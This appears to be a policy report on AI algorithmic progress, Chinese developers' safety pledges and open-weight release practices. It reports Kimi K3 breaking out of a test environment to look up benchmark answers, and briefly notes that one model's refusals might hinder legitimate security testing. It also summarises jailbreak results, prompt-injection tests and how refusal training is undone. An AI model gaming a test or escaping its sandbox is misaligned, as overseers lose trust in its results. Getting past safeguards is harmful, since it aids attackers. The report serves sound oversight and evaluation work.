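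A developer that relies on distillation also depends on its rivals, because it cannot query a model that they keep to themselves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as methods of detecting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the US official is right about the main cause, American companies could slow their competitors considerably by restricting access to their models. They could do much less to keep competitors from using better algorithms, which anyone can discover or read about.

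### What falling cost does to a fixed capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, and then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

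Here *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Llama models, used because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

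At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP (10^26/36) two years from now, slightly less than V3's training compute. The table shows what the same result would cost at V3's price per operation and how long it would take on a cluster like DeepSeek's.

| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | Rental cost | Time on 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $170 million | 4.7 years |
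| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $28 million | 9 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4.7 million | 48 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.8 million | 8 days |

Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that rate, the $4.7 million would halve in about two years. The fall in the compute needed for training also makes training compute a less reliable way for laws to decide which models to cover.

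The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama generations range from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold gain. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve equally at every scale, and they excluded distilled models, so the estimate omits one way newer developers save compute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute and estimates a yearly efficiency gain of 16 to 60 times. Earlier work found about three times. According to a reply posted under the paper, most of this result comes from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The objection also applies to the elevenfold comparison between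 Llama and V3. But even if the gain is only threefold a year, the two-year cost in the table is $19 million, which many large companies could afford.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues call this fall in the cost of a given level of performance the access effect, because it lets more organisations reach that level. They give an older example from image recognition, where training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let a developer train a better model for the same money. This effect also benefits the developers with the most compute, who usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead while older abilities spread.

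On Ho and colleagues' scale, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3. A developer with the latest methods that never increased its training compute would fall behind by another 0.25 units a year, or five to six months of progress at the frontier. To avoid falling further behind, it would have to increase its compute more than fourfold every year.

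Staying a little behind is much cheaper than leading, however. If both developers use equally good methods, one that is *L* years behind needs a fraction of the leader's compute equal to

e^(−0.55*L*/0.168).

A developer eight months behind the leader would need 11 per cent of the leader's compute, or 5 per cent with the lowest of the three values of *k* and 16 per cent with the highest. A developer two months behind would need 58 per cent. Eight months and two months are about the longest and shortest lags measured for newer developers in 2026. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could plausibly be eight months behind, but to be two months behind it would need better methods than the leader's, help from distillation, or tests that overstate its model's abilities.

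The leaders can also widen their advantage by spending more and keeping their methods secret. Some methods may favour them too. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a bigger advantage over its predecessor in larger training runs. The leaders' advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so more compute brought little further benefit and others could catch up. Many individual tasks have a ceiling like this, although none is in sight for general-purpose models.

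Chinese developers' main difficulty is getting chips. The United States banned sales of the H800 chip to China in 2023. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem is chip bans, not money. The former Alibaba engineer's account of distillation also suggests a chip shortage. On 16 November 2026, Washington announced further restrictions, but Chinese firms can still lawfully use some advanced American chips, including through cloud services.

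In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as partly dependent on investment in compute, since researchers need chips to test ideas. A developer with few chips would therefore make fewer discoveries, in addition to being limited to smaller training runs. It can make up some of the difference by using what others publish, but this does not help with methods that the leaders keep secret.

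The shortage has not made Chinese developers fall steadily further behind, although the performance effect alone would predict that. In cyber skills, their lag was shorter in 2026 than in 2025. Better methods and borrowing from the leaders have apparently offset much of the disadvantage so far. V3 also showed that export controls had not stopped Chinese developers from getting near the frontier. The controls probably hinder overtaking the leaders more than following them.

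Cheaper training therefore weakens one reason to think that only a few developers matter. The number of companies able to train a model of any given ability will keep growing, and many can already afford a run the size of V3's. Baidu used 2,016 H800s for its ERNIE 4.5, and MiniMax ran the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model on 512 H800s in three weeks, for about $530,000. The number able to build the very best models may stay small as long as those models need far more chips than most companies can get, or methods that their developers do not share. In that case, norms written for a few companies could still cover the first models with a dangerous ability, but would cover a shrinking share of the models that later acquire it.

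## Which Chinese developers have made safety pledges, and have they kept them?

Of the five Chinese developers that came close to the frontier in 2026, only Z.ai has signed the Seoul commitments, which it did in May 2024 under the name Zhipu. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi have not signed. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on 7 February 2025, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three (MLex, 2025).

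DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a Chinese pledge, the AIIA commitments of December 2024. Seventeen companies signed it at first and five more had joined by July 2025, but Moonshot and Xiaomi were not among them. Moonshot, whose models later came closest to the leaders, had by then signed neither pledge.

### Why so few Chinese firms signed at Seoul

The creators of the Seoul commitments tried to recruit more Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The paper adds that a company's absence did not necessarily mean it lacked interest.

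Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one, because policies last longer there if people can trace them to Chinese roots. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. This habit may be part of the explanation. Singer also suggests that fixed limits on risk were unattractive to a government that wanted AI to help the economy and was still worried about the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

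Singer, writing ten days before MiniMax and 01.AI joined, hoped that more Chinese firms would sign around the Paris summit. Those two fit the pattern, since they had signed the Chinese text in December. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed both as non-signatories of the Seoul commitments in July 2026. The index offers another partial explanation: Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises because they have other channels for dealing with their regulators and face different expectations. These explanations are inferred from how Chinese policy works, not from anything the companies have said. But if they are right, a Chinese firm's absence from a list drawn up by the British and South Korean governments is weak evidence that it could not be persuaded to make any commitments.

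### How the Chinese text differs from the Seoul text

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises. The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) and all three Chinese companies now on the Seoul list. Some of the wording is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, and Singer thinks they directly inspired it. Both texts call for companies to red-team their models (have specialists try to make them misbehave), put named people in charge of safety, and tell the public what their models can and cannot do.

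The table compares the Chinese text with the Seoul text in AGORA.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones |
| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before each release or update |
| Main concern of the tests | Severe risks | Reasoning, decision-making and reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
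| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If mitigation fails | No development or deployment | No rule |
| Data | No rule on training or user data | Detect tampering with training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it |
| Open source | No rule | "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company carries it out | Disclose safety measures and explain a model's abilities, limits and risks |

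The most important omission from the AIIA commitments is a promise to stop. Suppose a company finds that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that it cannot train the ability away, and that the risk exceeds its own threshold. A Seoul signatory has promised not to release the model. An AIIA signatory has promised only to have a process for reducing risks, so it could release the model without breaking its commitments. It must also define a baseline, but the text specifies no consequence for crossing it.

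In other respects the Chinese text covers more. The AIIA commitments are not limited to frontier models, so they still apply to older models that can do harm. They also require companies to test their own infrastructure for weaknesses and plan their response to security incidents. Their single phrase on open source covers a subject the Seoul text omits, but it does not specify which measures would be appropriate.

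Compliance with the AIIA commitments is harder to check because signatories have to "proactively disclose" their safety measures, and a paragraph in a service agreement might satisfy that. Seoul signatories had to publish a particular kind of document by a particular date, so anyone can see whether they did.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, reports that the first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, originally about research, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI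 in high-risk situations. A new seventh commits companies to take part in international discussions of safety. Concordia AI points out that the new text does not define the frontier risks. The revision also dropped the original's references to AI agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines).

### The government's part in the pledge

The Chinese government is closely involved in the commitments, although the text refers to self-regulation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the AI Industry Alliance, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), promotes the commitments and follows up on them. After the signing on 24 December 2024, CAICT asked companies to report by 15 March on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how their safety teams were structured and which datasets they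 used to test for safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged the signatories to share their own methods of evaluating risk. CAICT had no binding way to enforce the commitments.

Companies may still have taken the request seriously, because earlier pledges of this kind turned into law. In 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a self-discipline pledge. Singer writes that this work became the foundation of China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an alliance pledge may therefore get an early look at its future legal duties, and perhaps a chance to influence them.

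Chinese developers also have legal duties, whether or not they sign safety pledges. According to a summary the Future of Life Institute prepared for its reviewers, providers of AI services must register algorithms with the authorities, pass security assessments before deployment, label AI-generated content, keep records of where training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and loss of a licence. A national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally voluntary, but companies have to follow it in practice because regulators refer to it when judging whether they have met their binding duties. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the industry ministry and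 nine other bodies issued measures requiring companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects.

DeepSeek made no promise at Seoul, but it faces much heavier penalties in China than any Seoul signatory faces for breaking the commitments. However, the Chinese rules mostly deal with different dangers from those the commitments cover. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed the severe risks of frontier AI or set out how a developer should assess them. A local law in Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications but does not specify the risks, and it does not apply to the models of Z.ai, based in Beijing, or of DeepSeek and Alibaba, based in Zhejiang. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities of concern, but requires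 evaluation only for cyberattacks.

Non-binding guidance has gone further than the law. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee publishes, explicitly covers loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and about AI combined with biology. These may be the first steps towards binding rules, as happened with algorithms and deepfakes, but eighteen months after the AIIA commitments, the law still did not match even their modest language on frontier risks.

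### Have the Seoul signatories published frameworks?

None of the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list published a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, although MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before it opened. The six signatories that had still published nothing in late 2025, by METR's count, were:

- in China: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- elsewhere: Inflection AI of the United States, Mistral AI of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

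All three Chinese signatories were therefore missing, compared with three of the other 17, but three companies are too few to establish a national pattern. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) likewise concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and called compliance worldwide patchy.

At least two of the six, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, which did not assess the other four. An earlier sheet from the institute had recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly in operation, which conflicts with both METR's list and the July index. The earlier sheet most likely counted something less than a full framework, since the index states that Z.ai has none and recommends that it publish one.

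*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that a reader often could not tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of every other developer would score 54 per cent. Having a framework puts a company ahead of Z.ai by METR's test, but the practical difference may be small.

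The Chinese document that most resembles a Seoul-style framework came from a laboratory that did not sign the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, AI that does AI research without supervision, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. They then tested 18 leading models against it. The framework is a general guideline for developers, so it binds none of the companies whose models were tested. But it gives Chinese developers a detailed domestic example in their own language, and so one less reason to delay publishing their own frameworks.

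### How the July 2026 index graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most detailed comparison of Chinese and Western developers. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six fields. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies against fixed standards in the fields they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a field as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

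The table shows the overall scores next to the grades for one field, current harms. That field covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use and how well a model's safeguards hold up.

| Company | On the Seoul list | Published a framework | Overall score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | 2.01 | C |
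| Meta | yes | yes | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | yes | no | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba | no | no | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | yes | yes | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | no | no | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | yes | no | 0.33 | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba each received an overall grade of D-. DeepSeek of China, xAI of the United States and Mistral of Europe all failed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and the reviewers criticised even the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

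Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to its score. The seven signatories' scores range from 0.33 to 2.66. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, differ by only 0.01 points, about as much as one reviewer could change a score by moving one grade a single step. Alibaba also scored higher than two signatories, and DeepSeek higher than one. If anything, the index slightly favours signatories, because signing the commitments is one of its 37 indicators.

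Companies with a published framework tend to score higher. The top four all have one, though xAI also has one and failed. Part of this link exists because the index grades frameworks as one of its six fields. The leaders may also differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to the Seoul commitments. Some of the frameworks are older than the commitments, which may have mostly recorded what the more careful developers already did.

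The grades depend heavily on what companies make public. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its practices. Relying on disclosure probably hurts Chinese companies more, because they may report to regulators what American companies publish. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese law, but the reviewers may have overcorrected. According to the index, the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership".

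Still, when the institute looked for tests of whether companies' flagship models could help with biological or chemical weapons, it found none in the documents for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's Large 3, and no details of any in those for Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai did publish GLM-5's score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether a model can find flaws in real software, but the institute did not count this as risk assessment. Z.ai has also not published the risk thresholds it promised at Seoul, so the score cannot be compared with them.

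DeepSeek's silence does not break its pledge in the same way, because the AIIA commitments call for testing models before release but do not clearly require companies to publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether DeepSeek ran all of the tests it promised or none of them.

### What the Chinese signatories disclosed

In July 2025 CAICT and the alliance opened a website about how companies were carrying out the AIIA commitments. It lists five new signatories (Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) and summarises 43 common practices, which CAICT had been collecting since March. Concordia AI judged the summaries fairly generic, with little about individual companies. CAICT had originally asked for team structures and test datasets, but much less than that was made public. Even so, a state body asked companies for evidence and published summaries within seven months of the signing,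 whereas no body has that job under the Seoul commitments.

DeepSeek does not seem to have then withdrawn its support, though there is some dispute about this. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". The opposing view is that this "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had any reason to sign, and that DeepSeek had just helped to show how it carried out the original promises. The evidence favours this view. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17 and mentions no departures, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed DeepSeek as a signatory of the July 2025 text. Even so, DeepSeek may not have formally endorsed the additions made that July.

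The alliance has since added narrower commitments on the safety of AI agents, which thirteen Chinese companies have signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### What tests in China have found

CAICT tests models as well as collecting promises, so in principle it could check whether developers keep them. Its safety benchmark has included topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but its May 2025 update covered only hallucination, which means presenting false statements as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a newsletter issue that translates part of a CAICT report, notes that all 15 models tested had hallucination rates above 10 per cent. Those rates are useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot, but have little bearing on the severe risks in the Seoul text.

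Another set of CAICT's tests did cover a severe risk. Most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against people seeking help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This finding comes from a Chinese state body rather than a foreign competitor. It suggests that Chinese models' safeguards were weak in late 2025, nearly a year after the AIIA commitments.

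However, the public cannot use these results to check whether a particular company has kept its pledges, because CAICT tends not to identify companies in its results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT tested 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek, in July 2025, and that most of the results it released were anonymous. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 evaluations. If participation is voluntary, companies with the weakest safeguards have a good reason not to register.

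CAICT's interest in severe risks seems to be growing from a low level. In a November 2025 report, it accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. In February 2026, it released a second version of its benchmark, with new tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Those categories are much closer to what Western safety frameworks cover than anything in the original AIIA text.

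Concordia AI runs its own tests of frontier models through a public monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Such a rise can happen because new models are more capable, even if no company has become more careless, but it does mean that safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities.

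In September and October, Concordia AI reported precautions by three Chinese companies. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance created a new safety department, and Moonshot limited Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Z.ai had signed both sets of commitments, and ByteDance's cloud business had signed the Chinese one. Moonshot was on neither the Seoul list nor the AIIA list of July 2025.

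## What can a developer still promise once its model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model, see what they do with it, fix every copy or take it back. The promises it can still keep are mostly about what it does before release. Moonshot, for example, uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. In August, the model drew scrutiny for breaking out of a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot could train its next model differently, but it couldn't correct the copies people had already downloaded.

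### Which duties survive

The table lists the main duties in a typical safety framework.

| Duty | While only the developer runs the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Before release and at any time afterwards | Before release; later tests can only warn people |
| Limit access | Vet customers and close accounts | No control over downloaded copies |
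| Monitor use | Log requests and look for misuse | Only on the developer's own service |
| Patch safeguards | Fix them for all users at once | Publish a corrected version, which nobody has to use |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Impossible |
| Report risks and incidents | Possible | Possible, but with much less information about use |

Most of the losses arise because other people now run the model. Requests to a closed model pass through its developer's servers, where the developer can filter and record them. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that whoever runs a downloaded model becomes responsible for access controls, logging and monitoring. A criminal gang has no reason to take on that work, though a bank might do it well.

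Closed models have weak safeguards too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, researchers at the non-profit Far.ai tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. These are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses for all their users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

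According to AISI, anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it decline harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change. Developers cannot check every adaptation. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

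Safeguards that protect the user are more durable than those that stop the user from harming other people, because the user wants to keep that protection. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents could trick GLM-5.2 into carrying out an attacker's task. None of the publicly known attacks worked. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 has good reason to keep that resistance.

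A developer's other duties still apply on its own service, which many people will keep using. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). However, anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can rent hardware and run their own copy, so the developer will mostly be monitoring people who have no reason to avoid it.

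A developer's licence still applies after the weights are public. Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence can influence a company that has assets and a reputation to lose, but it does little to restrain anyone else. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence forbade it.

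Under the Seoul promise, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges that the risk left after its countermeasures is below its threshold. It can count filters, monitoring and account closures as countermeasures for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it should count only those that a downloader cannot undo. The same model's risk could therefore be below the threshold as a paid service and above it as a download. The developer also has to allow for improvements that others make later, for instance by connecting the model to new tools.

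The Seoul text does not specify any of this, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. One company can therefore release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

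### How well safeguards held up in tests

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards in two ways and got very different results. It first gave the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The model still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that required building a working attack on known software flaws in up to 300 steps. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. The second result matters more because real attackers don't need to reveal their plans to the model.

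GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded how complete the answers were, not whether they were correct, so the result does not show how much they would have helped anyone.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with all the safeguards their developers provide to the public, including filters outside the model. This fairly compares what a person intent on misuse would face, though not the models themselves, and Z.ai's own service might have refused more requests. If anything, the comparison makes GLM-5.2 look safer than it would be in that person's hands, because CAISI left intact the safeguards in the weights, which that person could try to remove.

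The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive cyber skills or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. The GLM-5.2 result appears to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks, like those in CAISI's second test, did not state any bad intent. Opus 4.7's refusals might also hinder a security team trying to check its own systems.

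Moonshot's Kimi K3 did no better. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or carrying out offensive operations in a simulation. They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, and they did not compare its safeguards with those of American models, which they tested with the outer safeguards disabled. They published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot uploaded the weights four days later, as planned.

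Anthropic ran simulated tests on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits from this comparison, but the result is consistent with what CAISI and SaferAI found for GLM-5.2.

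### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to make a model that lacks the dangerous ability in the first place. This protection should last longer than training the model to refuse, because a downloader would have to train the ability into the model rather than just remove the refusals.

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. It published the results, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes.

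It then compared versions with and without the cuts on a private test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to run arbitrary code on the target. Within three attempts, the version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the original Kimi K3 33.3 per cent.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only a sixth of what the model had gained over K3. An attacker can also recover some of the loss by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to do as well as the version without the cuts did in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so it would probably need more.

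The skill that remains presumably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot's customers pay for. Removing much more of that skill could make the model worse at ordinary coding. The cuts also affect defenders, who look for the same flaws to fix them.

The benefit to the public was smaller than 9.5 points, because other open models were available. Constantin reports that Moonshot measured DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 85.7 per cent on the same test. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open-weight score from at least 85.7 to 90.5 per cent, so the cuts lowered the best open-weight score by at most 4.8 points. That reduction still has some value, and few developers have published a comparison of this kind, but outsiders cannot check it because Moonshot keeps the test private.

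Moonshot explained its decision with the general principle that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But this compares the models' abilities and not their safeguards. As SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said of GLM-5.2, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A weaker open model that agrees to build an attack is more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model that refuses.

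### Staging the release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it scored 54.4 per cent at building attacks on Chrome's code engine, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August.

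*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai sacrificed little by waiting two weeks, which is a short delay even in this industry.

A staged release can give defenders a head start, although two weeks is very little time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. It also gives the developer a last chance to change its mind, but this means little unless the developer says in advance which results would stop the release. Z.ai has published no risk thresholds, so nobody outside the company knows which findings from its partners would have stopped the release.

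The protections Z.ai added were also poorly suited to a model that anyone can download. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring happen outside the weights, so a downloaded copy runs without them unless its new owner sets them up. The training comes with the weights, but others can undo it. Anthropic's tests, published a month after the weights came out, suggest that two weeks of strengthening the protections had not achieved much.

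### Holding a model back

The surest protection is not to publish the weights. Anthropic neither published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, nor sold access to the general public. It gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. These defenders had over four months before the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability to build complete attacks, became public, about nine times as long as Z.ai's partners had.

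The drawback is that somebody has to choose who counts as trusted. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to this arrangement. It argued that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software need such tools too, and that a limited group of closed-model companies should not control them.

How much a developer loses by withholding its weights depends on how it makes money. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the Qwen family. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a dispute at Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about income from paid access. Z.ai has more to lose. One of its directors, Li Zixuan, said that American customers will not accept paid access to a Chinese company's servers,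 so Z.ai has to publish its weights to enter that market. Z.ai's leaders kept their main model closed in 2024 but changed their minds because of the attention DeepSeek's R1 received.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights make developers easier to check. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it, without needing Z.ai's permission. In 2024, by contrast, the UK's AISI had to wait for leading developers to grant it early access to their models. AISI also does some of its safety research on open models, because the work requires access to the weights. This scrutiny comes too late to stop a release, but it can correct a developer's claims and inform decisions about the next model.

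Price is another argument for open models, especially for poorer countries. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at its simulated attack on a company network. It estimates that the same amount of work would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheaper models did not get as far in every case. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Cheung and Wang report quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. Countries can also adapt an open model to their own needs, as Singapore's national AI programme did with Qwen.

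The third benefit is independence. Nobody can recall an open model, which causes the main danger but also means that no company or government can take the model away from a hospital or ministry that relies on it. Users of closed models can lose access. American officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos models for a time in 2026 and then allowed only a limited return, according to a report cited by eWeek. But open weights do not end all dependence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries using China's open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, and regards this as an advantage for China.

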